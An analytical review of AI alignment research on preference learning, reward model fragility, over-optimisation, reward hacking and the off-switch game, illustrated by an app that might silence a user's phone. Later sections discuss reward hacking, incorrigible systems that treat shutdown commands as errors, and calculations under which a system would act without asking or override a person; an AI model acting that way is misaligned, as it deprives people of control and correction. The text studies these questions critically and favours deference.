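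Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have advantages. The data are available, economists have long studied the approach, and a system could use it to respond to people in real time. But people rarely face emergencies, so their behaviour shows little about what they would want in one. People also want things that harm them, sometimes because they are addicted or heavily discount the future. Some of their preferences concern other people's private lives, and some are malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may come to accept having little. A reward model fitted to that person's choices would score a deprived life as good enough.

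Information would correct some of these preferences but not the malicious ones, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. One could define rationality as requiring worthwhile ends, so that no one could rationally devote their life to counting blades of grass. But philosophers disagree about whether rationality constrains which ends people have and, if it does, which ends it requires.

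Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests. Most people accept that health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships are part of a good life. But it can be in someone's interest to steal, and in a society's interest to punish an innocent scapegoat to prevent a riot. A designer would still need principles for weighing one person's interests against another's, and for deciding whether animals and future people count.

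He therefore favours values, which can combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. This gives preferences wide scope, within a limit that isn't based on preferences.

Gabriel adds that in practice a system can align only with people's beliefs about value, not with value itself. A designer could use these beliefs as evidence of what is valuable, in which case a whole society can be wrong and a reward model that departs from its beliefs can be correct. Or the designer could use them because people have to live together under rules they can accept, in which case the beliefs matter even when they are false. Gabriel leans towards the second use, arguing that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles when people reasonably disagree, not to discover the true moral theory.

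### What is wrong with preferences as a target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises four assumptions that it calls preferentist: that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

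Against the first assumption, they argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values, in three steps. Ana might first evaluate each evening separately for rest, pleasure and contact with friends, then weigh these against each other as far as she can, and finally decide. A record of her decision leaves out the first two steps, so it gives little guidance about a new kind of evening.

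Sometimes a person can't rank two options even after weighing them. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a rich country without political freedom. They might find that neither option is better, but that the two aren't equally good either. A reward model that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because either one number is higher or the two are equal.

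The usual reply is that a rational person must be able to rank everything, because others could exploit a person who can't. Suppose Ana can't rank a weekend of hiking against a weekend with her sister, and still can't when the hike comes with a £10 voucher. She starts with the hike and the voucher, swaps them for the weekend with her sister, then swaps that for the hike alone. Each swap seemed permissible, but she has lost the voucher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work by Thornley and Petersen, which is never to accept something worse than an option one has already turned down. Ana would then refuse the second swap without having to rank the two weekends. This seems to me a good answer to the exploitation argument, although it requires her to remember what she has turned down.

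Expected utility theory also provides little basis for judging which preferences are acceptable. It is a theory of how to pursue what one wants, whether that is reading or cruelty.

A developer might let the reward depend on the user's request, so that a system with many kinds of task can aim at different things in different contexts. But the system could then increase its reward by influencing what the user requests. Suppose a writing assistant typically earns 9 points for proofreading and 6 for criticising an argument. If it maximises its total over a day, it can gain by steering the user towards proofreading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant a full ranking of outcomes within any fixed sequence of requests, but no ranking between different sequences, so that it doesn't favour one kind of request over another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into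 a system at scale.

They still see a use for reward models in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result.

### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences, as the target for a general assistant, with the norms of its social role. The assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

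They argue that reward models often aim at such standards already. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, judged how well answers followed instructions and met standards such as helpfulness, not how much they would enjoy the answers as users. OpenAI nevertheless described the training as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group of people. An annotator who likes flattery can still mark a frank answer as better. On this interpretation, the comparisons are evidence about a standard, which an annotator can misapply without being wrong about their own tastes.

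That is a convincing account of what developers ask annotators to do, but it is less certain that annotators do it. Someone who likes flattery may find a flattering answer more helpful without noticing why.

The proposed ideal is an assistant that doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one context applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse to help someone who wants to hurt them.

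Here the assistant treats Ana's preferences as information it needs to do its job. But the ideal doesn't settle what to do at bedtime. Respect for her choice favours giving her the phone, while respect for the values behind her morning request favours keeping it off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of standards, and they think society will have to decide on one collectively.

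A role can also have bad standards. If a company defines a good video app as one that holds people's attention, the app meets that standard by keeping Ana awake. A role's standards therefore need some justification from outside the role.

### Standards that people could agree to

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for that justification in agreement among the people a system affects. The main alternative is to combine everyone's preferences, which has support from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

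U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat each possibility as equally likely.

Suppose a developer asks whether a language model should be able to reproduce copyrighted stories. If 900 readers would each gain 1 and 100 writers would each lose 5, the equally weighted sum is 900 − 500 = 400, so the model should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, because respect for the writers requires taking their claims seriously. For judgements of harm, a developer could give more weight to the people most exposed to it, who may also know more about it. (The Borda count that standard training produces does neither.)

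The broader proposal is that people negotiate norms for each kind of system. Preferences then matter partly through consent, since people accept or reject norms based on what they want. Groups that could never agree on a common scale for judging all outcomes might still agree that an assistant shouldn't help anyone commit fraud.

When people can't agree or can't meet, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes use the norms that those people would accept if they could negotiate. This makes the proposal more practical but weakens its claim to rest on consent. A developer who predicts that Ana would accept a rule has not obtained her agreement, and the prediction could be wrong. Rosati asks why an imaginary adviser should have authority over a real person, and the same question applies to imaginary negotiators.

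### Written principles

Developers can also write down the standards they want a reward model to apply. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then trains on the revisions. A language model can also compare two answers using the principles, and developers can train a reward model on these comparisons instead of human ones. Human preferences then affect the scores through the people who write the principles, and through the human writing from which the language model learned what words like "harmful" mean. In a collective version of the method, members of the public propose the principles, which adds an element of consent.

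*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) criticises this approach. It classes Anthropic's constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, as "values-as-text", and objects that plain text doesn't define what a value is or how values relate to each other. Suppose a model's principle is to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of each. The principle doesn't specify which kind of help counts. Adding a second principle about safety may have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Public consultation doesn't necessarily make the text more precise, since one consultation produced the principle "The AI should be fun".

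These ambiguities are real, but the argument rests mostly on examples. We would need experiments to find out how often a language model interprets a principle inconsistently, and the answer may change as models improve. More structure also wouldn't remove the need for judgement, because someone would still have to decide how helpfulness relates to learning before writing it down.

### Lasting values and passing wants

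Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value as an alternative to both preferences and plain text. A preference ordering is thin because it records that someone ranks A above B but not why. A thick model limits what can count as a value, somewhat as a grammar constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. It might require a value to be part of living well and not just a means to something else, to connect with how people actually justify their choices, or to hold up from many points of view, as honesty tends to. It might also require an explanation of why replacing one value with another would be an improvement, for instance because the new value corrects an omission.

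One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and co-authors. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with a position, for example that the chatbot should tell her what the Bible says. The interviewer then asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, and on reflection some of them mentioned whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. The method records these criteria as values if people care about them for their own sake.

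In the second stage, participants judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in a given situation becomes wiser. The method combines these judgements into a graph to find the values ranked wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

An interviewer could ask Ana what she attends to when she picks her phone. If she says she looks for messages from her sister, the phone serves a value she would probably want to keep. If she can name nothing except the next video, the interviewer might treat the pick as a passing want. The interview could distinguish these two cases, which look the same in her choice data. It also avoids the assumption that books serve her values and phones don't.

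The tests don't all draw the same distinction, however. Wanting something for its own sake is different from wanting it for a long time. A person can want money all their life only as a means, and can enjoy a sunset for its own sake for five minutes. A designer would have to ask Ana more than once to find out which of her wants last.

The second stage also relies on preferences, since a person who judges one value wiser than another is making a comparison. These comparisons may be better evidence than Ana's picks because they come with reasons. The 89% figure is evidence that people would accept the outcome, but it would be just as high if they all shared the same mistake. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

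### A separate score for each value

Another group of researchers starts from a list of named values and learns a score for each. The grounding function in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists how an option e scores on each of the values v₁ to vₘ:

G(e) = (A₁(e), A₂(e), …, Aₘ(e))

A person's value system is a ranking of the options based on these scores. In the paper's example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

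city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The traveller prefers the motorway, although it scores worse on the value with the larger weight. The weights mean little without the units. If the efficiency scores were −18 and −21, the same weights would favour the city route, with a total of −38 against −43.2 for the motorway.

A function that measures a route's sustainability doesn't explain why sustainability is good or why anyone should care about it, so it doesn't provide grounding in the philosophers' sense.

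In one experiment, simulated firefighters act on two values: professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. For each value, the researchers gave a neural network 10,000 comparisons between sequences of actions. They then combined the learned scores using various weights, and the combined scores ranked 98.7% to 99.5% of 1,000 random pairs correctly. The method also recovered weights of 0.401 and 0.601 from the behaviour of a firefighter whose weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

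These figures show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The comparisons came from the true scores and included exactly how much better one sequence was than the other, which human raters could at best approximate. The simulated firefighters also added up their values with fixed weights, as the method assumes.

A second experiment, on a map of Shanghai's roads, shows that the method can infer the wrong values even then. One simulated traveller gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method inferred weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Both sets of weights lead to the same routes, except when routes tie, because driving on faster roads in the simulation also tends to use less fuel. A designer who relied on the inferred weights would wrongly conclude that the traveller cares about the environment. The mistake would start to matter if the fastest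 roads became the most polluting.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. Each person says which of two courses of action better serves a named value, and which they prefer overall. From these answers, the method learns one shared grounding and a separate set of weights for each cluster of similar people. "Coherence" measures how well the shared grounding fits people's own understanding of a value. It is 1 minus the average share of comparisons on which a person's understanding disagrees with the shared grounding. If people disagree with it on 2 comparisons out of 20 on average, coherence is 0.9.

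The researchers assume that people nearly agree about what values mean and differ mainly in their priorities. That may be reasonable in medicine, where professionals have long discussed terms such as "autonomy". It is doubtful for fairness, which can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. If half the group means one and half the other, no shared grounding can achieve coherence above 0.5 on the cases where the two conflict.

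This approach uses human comparisons as evidence of what the value words mean. But the weights represent each person's or cluster's overall preferences, so the final target is still a preference ranking. The designer gains a ranking broken into parts that people can inspect and dispute.

### Axioms instead of data

All the methods that learn from people can inherit bias from the way their data was collected. Suppose 40% of adults would like an app to silence their phones at night, but a developer has data only from people who installed a screen-time app, 80% of whom would like this. A million records from these users would give a very precise estimate of 80%, because more data of the same kind reduces random error but not this bias. People who use a system trained on such data may also come to choose what it recommends, and their choices become the next set of data, which can reinforce the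 bias.

In prescriptive alignment, the designer first sets requirements, or axioms, that the system must satisfy. An axiom might require that rankings not be circular, or that the system prefer A to B if everybody does. Empirical alignment instead fits the system to people's observed behavior. A statistical argument for the prescriptive approach is that a biased sample of behavior can't distort an axiom that was not derived from it.

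But whoever chooses the axioms can also be biased. Many alignment researchers took the axioms of expected utility theory for granted, including one that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject, which requires every pair of options to be ranked. Axioms also tend to leave much undecided. Harsanyi's conditions imply a weighted sum but allow one group to get nearly all the weight. And a designer still needs evidence about Ana to know whether she would rather read tonight.

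I think the argument succeeds against fitting a model to whatever data happen to be available, but it doesn't show that axioms can replace data. Relying on data alone also requires assumptions. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask people to make, so selecting a few requires some idea of what matters. The main advantage of an explicit axiom is that people can argue about it before anyone uses it.

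### The case for keeping preferences

Preferences have several advantages as a target. They are much easier to measure than interests, which Gabriel says nobody can observe directly. Ana also knows things about her evenings that a designer doesn't, such as whether a video cheered her up after a bad day. Even if she chooses badly, many people would say the choice is hers. A reward model that aims at someone else's idea of her good could give a company a reason to overrule her and a way to present this as being for her benefit.

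One objection to aiming a reward model at something other than preferences is that doing so is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people for their own benefit. Critics of preferences take this objection seriously. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that tries to infer a user's "true" values without principled limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto the user's behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear that a single system built to serve humanity's combined preferences would end up imposing its creators' values.

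The argument from measurement is weaker than it looks, because the wrong thing can also be easy to measure. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement data in a recommender system, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. Each figure is easy to collect, but each is further than the last from what the user wanted. If the app's design keeps Ana scrolling, her evening picks partly reflect that design.

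Respect for Ana's judgement is a stronger argument, but it mainly concerns who may decide rather than which evening is better. A reward model could therefore aim at her interests while the app that uses it needs her permission to act. Her preferences would then be fallible evidence for the score and would also limit what the app may do with it.

Such a limit has to specify which preference counts as permission. If the app silences the phone because Ana asked it to at breakfast, it is acting on a request, which is different from acting on her sleep records without asking. But she may withdraw the request at bedtime. The designer could ask her in advance whether a change of mind at eleven at night should count, and perhaps offer a ten-minute delay instead of a refusal. Her answer would give the app some authority over the later choice, but only as much as she agrees to when asked.

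## When a reward model disagrees with people, which should give way?

Suppose Ana reaches for her phone at bedtime, but the app's reward model scores reading a book higher. The model may have learned something true about her evenings, such as how often she regrets spending them on her phone. Or it may have learned to score longer descriptions higher because the descriptions of reading in its training data were longer than those of phone use. Its disagreement with Ana would look the same in either case.

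A reward model's disagreement with someone's choice is a correction if its score is closer than the choice to what the model should measure, and a misreading if the score depends on something irrelevant to that target. A developer can often detect a misreading without knowing the right answer. For example, the length of a description shouldn't affect which evening is better for Ana, so the developer can shorten the description of reading and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the original ranking gave no reason to overrule her. If it doesn't, the ranking could still be wrong for another reason.

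### Scores that change with the wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) ran checks of this kind on ten leading reward models. The researchers started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. They then altered the text in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing it, adding typos or surrounding it with quotation marks.

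Accuracy fell for every type of model tested, sometimes below the 50% expected from random guessing. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct answer always has its final result in a box, and the wrong one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. This is clear evidence of misreading, because the format has nothing to do with whether the mathematics is right. Some other changes were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code.

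Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Compared with standard training, accuracy on ordinary chat prompts fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on the original text but rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on the altered text. The penalty also helped with changes that the training had not included. But on safety prompts, accuracy on the altered text fell slightly. Consistency is not enough, since a model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly consistent.

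*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models against worst-case rewording. For each pair that a reward model ranked correctly, software found the words that most affected the scores, and GPT-4o replaced them with wording meant to preserve the meaning. This was repeated until the ranking flipped, for up to 15 rounds. Across four reward models and two datasets, the search reversed 28% to 64% of the correct rankings.

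These figures don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip a ranking. Some of the rewrites may have made an answer worse. In one example, a calm reply to someone who drinks to relieve stress became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a human rater could reasonably mark down. The worst case still matters, because training also pushes a language model toward wording that raises its score.

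The same paper reports that these flips can be detected inside the reward model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which converts a network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For one reward model, a classifier using these features distinguished flipped pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% using the raw activity. Accuracy dropped to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had probably learned, in part, to recognise GPT-4o's style.

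### Features that accompany good answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) attributes this fragility to superficial cues in the training data. A cue can help predict a preference without being a reason for it. If Ana usually reads with her bedside lamp on, a model could predict many of her picks just from whether the lamp is on. Its predictions would fail once she started using her phone with the lamp on.

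Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much damage such a link can do. They used answers that already had separate ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions, and labelled one answer as better according to a fixed formula:

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

They then varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data. With a correlation of 0.9, the reward model ranked 67.6% of new pairs correctly when the ratings were related as they had been in training, but only 57.8% when high ratings on one tended to accompany low ratings on the other. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The correlation roughly doubled the loss in accuracy, from about 5 points to about 10. Because the labels came from the formula, they contained no human mistakes for the model to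 correct, and any disagreement with them was the model's error. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so the problem isn't confined to artificial extremes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment concerned raters' aims. In HH-RLHF, raters who judged helpfulness wrote requests for assistance, while raters who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers trained three kinds of reward model on these data and gave each model the rater's aim. They then tested the models on combinations missing from the data, such as a rater concerned with harmlessness judging answers to a request for assistance. Measured against artificial labels, all three were just below 55% accurate. Accuracy improved when the training data included more such combinations, which suggests that developers should assign prompts to raters instead of letting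 raters write their own.

### Whose opinions score highly

Opinion questions often have no correct answer to compare a score with. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score each possible reply to survey questions on subjects such as politics and personal relationships. She converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

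How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But the models tended to match the same groups better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt, or an instruction to answer as one of its members, had little effect and usually didn't bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

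The method may exaggerate the bias. If a model gives all the replies similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal, and it will best match whichever groups are most evenly divided. Elle also collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

If a reward model's scores should represent the whole population, a tilt towards some groups is an error. If they should represent the raters, the tilt may accurately reflect who the raters were. In both cases, the tilt does not correct the groups that the model matches badly, because nothing in the scores shows that those groups are mistaken.

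### Pushing the score too far

A reward model with a few errors can still rank most ordinary answers well. Training a language model against it is riskier, because training searches for high-scoring answers, and some score highly only because of an error. Over-optimisation occurs when raising the reward model's score further makes the answers worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

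Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both reward models. They optimised it either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

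They measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It then falls, and at d = 5 the answers are no better than at the start. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

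Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies did little better than chance. Penalizing movement away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

Random noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. A gain of 2 on the proxy then brings an average gain of 1 on the gold score. The proxy overstates the improvement, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. The fall must therefore come from either a different kind of noise or systematic errors, such as high scores for a format that has no connection with quality.

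### What later work has changed

Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

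Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let K be the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards among answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

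σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K sets the limit when there is little optimisation, and the data set it after that. If p = 1, the data limit is about 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. This implies that a developer should let K grow roughly in line with ln(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

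In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This test is much larger than the one in 2022, but it still uses a reward model in place of people, so it can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. The proof also assumes that learning about one answer gives no information about any other, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers.

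Another response is to trust high scores less when they are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several estimates of each action's value and collects several ratings of the action. The method reduces the weight of a reward when the estimates or the raters disagree. An action with a high average but wide disagreement can then rank below one with a slightly lower average and little disagreement. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which the agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators.

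The method assumes that errors tend to be larger where the reward models' estimates disagree more. That seems reasonable for unfamiliar situations, but not for a shortcut that all the models have learned. If every correct result in the training data appeared in a box, several reward models could all give a high score to a wrong answer in a box. And when raters disagree because they want different things, the discount lowers the scores of answers that only some people like.

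### Treating a choice as evidence

All these methods optimise a learned reward that the person can no longer change while the system is acting. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, the system keeps learning from the person. Both have the same reward function, but only the person knows it. The system starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them from what the person does. It has a reason to pay attention to the person because their choices are evidence about the reward it is trying to earn.

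*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The paper shows that if the robot is uncertain what the person wants and the person is somewhat rational, the robot benefits from letting the person decide.

Suppose that the action is silencing Ana's phone tonight. The app gives this a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth

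0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and doing nothing is worth 0. If Ana always knows which case she is in, asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is greater than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If Ana is wrong one time in five, for example, asking is worth 4. When she says no, the probability that silencing the phone would be good falls from 0.6 to

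(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

so the app should obey her even though she might be wrong.

### Does a separate model license overriding people?

A difference between a system's reward and people's preferences is not enough to justify overriding them. In this calculation, the +10 and −10 could measure how good the evening is for Ana rather than what she prefers, with her answer as fallible evidence (the evidential view). The app should still ask her and do as she says, even if she is wrong nearly 40% of the time.

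But the calculation can also justify acting without asking. If p is the app's probability that the action is good, acting is better than asking whenever Ana's error rate, e, is greater than 1 − p. An app that is 95% sure should stop asking once her error rate exceeds 5%, and one that is completely sure should stop if she ever errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff for a robot that people can switch off. The robot has less reason to let them do so if it is too certain what they want and knows they are irrational, but if it is too uncertain, it defers so often that it is of little use.

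A designer who counts every evening with the phone as a lapse might set e at 0.7. Asking Ana would then be worth −1, less than doing nothing. If her mistakes were that regular, the best policy would be to ask her and do the opposite, which would be worth 3. Such a high error rate deserves distrust because her objections would then count as permission. Her behaviour alone can't establish the rate, which depends on a normative assumption about which picks are mistakes.

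(Someone who objects to paternalism could accept all the numbers and still deny that the app may silence her phone without permission.)

### When the system's own model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and co-authors studied a robot that uses a person's orders to estimate how much the person cares about various features of the result. If the robot's model leaves out a feature the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more, and still does better than one that obeys every order.

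For example, an app that considers only sleep and screen time cannot represent Ana's wish to hear from her sister. When she asks for her phone back, the app can only treat the request as a mistake. Milli and co-authors recommend giving the robot a more complex model, so that any errors tend towards obedience. They also give it a way to detect missing features. A robot that uses a standard estimation method should nearly always obey the person's first order, so if its model favours disobeying that order, the model is probably missing something.

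They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. That reasoning holds for a perfect model, but a robot with a seriously incomplete one may be just as confident.

A system that learns values has a reason to obey a shutdown command only if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes this reason. Suppose that every reward function in the app's set assigns +10 to silencing the phone. The app can then only treat Ana's "no" as an error, however often she repeats it. Carey argues for systems that would obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works, even if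 the model of human values is wrong.

Even a correct model and a person who makes no mistakes may leave the system unsure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies an "inference ceiling", which occurs when every best action for the person's true goal is also a best action for some other goal. Suppose Ana must switch her lamp on to read, but it makes no difference when she uses her phone, so she then switches it on half the time. If the app starts with equal probabilities and sees her switch it on, the probability that she wants to read is

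0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

Ana has acted perfectly, but the app is still uncertain about what she wants. If it treated its best guess as certain, it would have no reason to ask her.

Making the system also uncertain about its own model of human error is of limited help in these cases if the uncertainty is only about e. Suppose the app assigns equal probability to e being 0.1 and 0.7. The average is 0.4, so asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as if e were known to be 0.4. The uncertainty is a reason to learn more about Ana's errors before acting, but it doesn't by itself make her answer tonight more valuable.

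The reply is more convincing when doubt about Ana's errors also casts doubt on the app's view of what is good for her. The designer may have used one assumption, that her evening picks are lapses, to set both numbers. Suppose that p is 0.6 and e is 0.7 if the assumption is true, but p is 0.4 and e is 0.1 if it is false:

| | Evening picks are lapses | Evening picks are not lapses | Average, if equally likely |
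|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the phone without asking | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Ask Ana and do as she says | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ask Ana and do the opposite | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking her and doing as she says is now the best policy, and it beats acting without asking until the designer is more than 62.5% sure that the picks are lapses. This result depends on the invented numbers, but the reason for it is general, because the same mistake can make a system both overconfident about what is good and too ready to dismiss the person who objects.

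### What would justify trusting a correction?

To be sure enough to overrule Ana, the designer needs evidence that the model didn't already use. One test is whether she later endorses the correction. For example, the app could silence her phone for an evening and then ask whether she was glad.

Ana's answer may depend on the time of day, as her picks do, so the designer should ask her both at breakfast and at bedtime. The correction may also lead her to approve of it, since a person who never has her phone at night may stop missing it. Silencing the phone on randomly chosen nights would help, because the designer could then compare her answers. If Ana is glad about 80% of the evenings when the app silenced it and also about 80% of the evenings when it didn't, her approval is better evidence that she is easily pleased than that the correction was right.

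Another test is to predict decisions that were not in the training data. This catches many misreadings, but it can miss some if the new decisions repeat the correlations in the old ones. When the ratings were correlated in training, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward model lost only 1.7 points on similar new pairs. The larger failure appeared only on pairs without that correlation.

Testing a reward model on how well it predicts ordinary decisions also penalizes models that correct real mistakes. A model that ranks the book first matches only 30% of Ana's evening picks, while one that ranks the phone first matches 70%. If her phone picks are mistakes, the model that reproduces them scores higher. A fairer test would check whether the model predicts what she does once the supposed cause of the mistake is gone. If the designer thinks she underestimates how long she will spend on her phone,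 the app could show her at bedtime that half an hour usually becomes two hours. The correction gains support if she then starts picking the book, and loses it if she still picks the phone 70% of the time. But someone has to decide which conditions count as removing a mistake. Telling her how long she usually spends seems fair, whereas telling her that clever people read would just be pressure.

The designer could also check whether different ways of asking give the same answer. Ana could compare two evenings, rate each one separately, explain what she values in an interview, or say how much she would pay to have the phone locked away. Suppose that the designer starts with no opinion, and that three methods each favour the better option 70% of the time. If they err independently and all favour the book, the probability that the book is better is

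0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

If all three just repeat one belief of Ana's, the probability is still 0.7, so the designer should choose methods likely to go wrong in different ways. An interview may overstate the book's appeal, while a bedtime pick may depend on which book is within reach. If both favoured the book, that would be better evidence than two interviews that did, though both could still be wrong.
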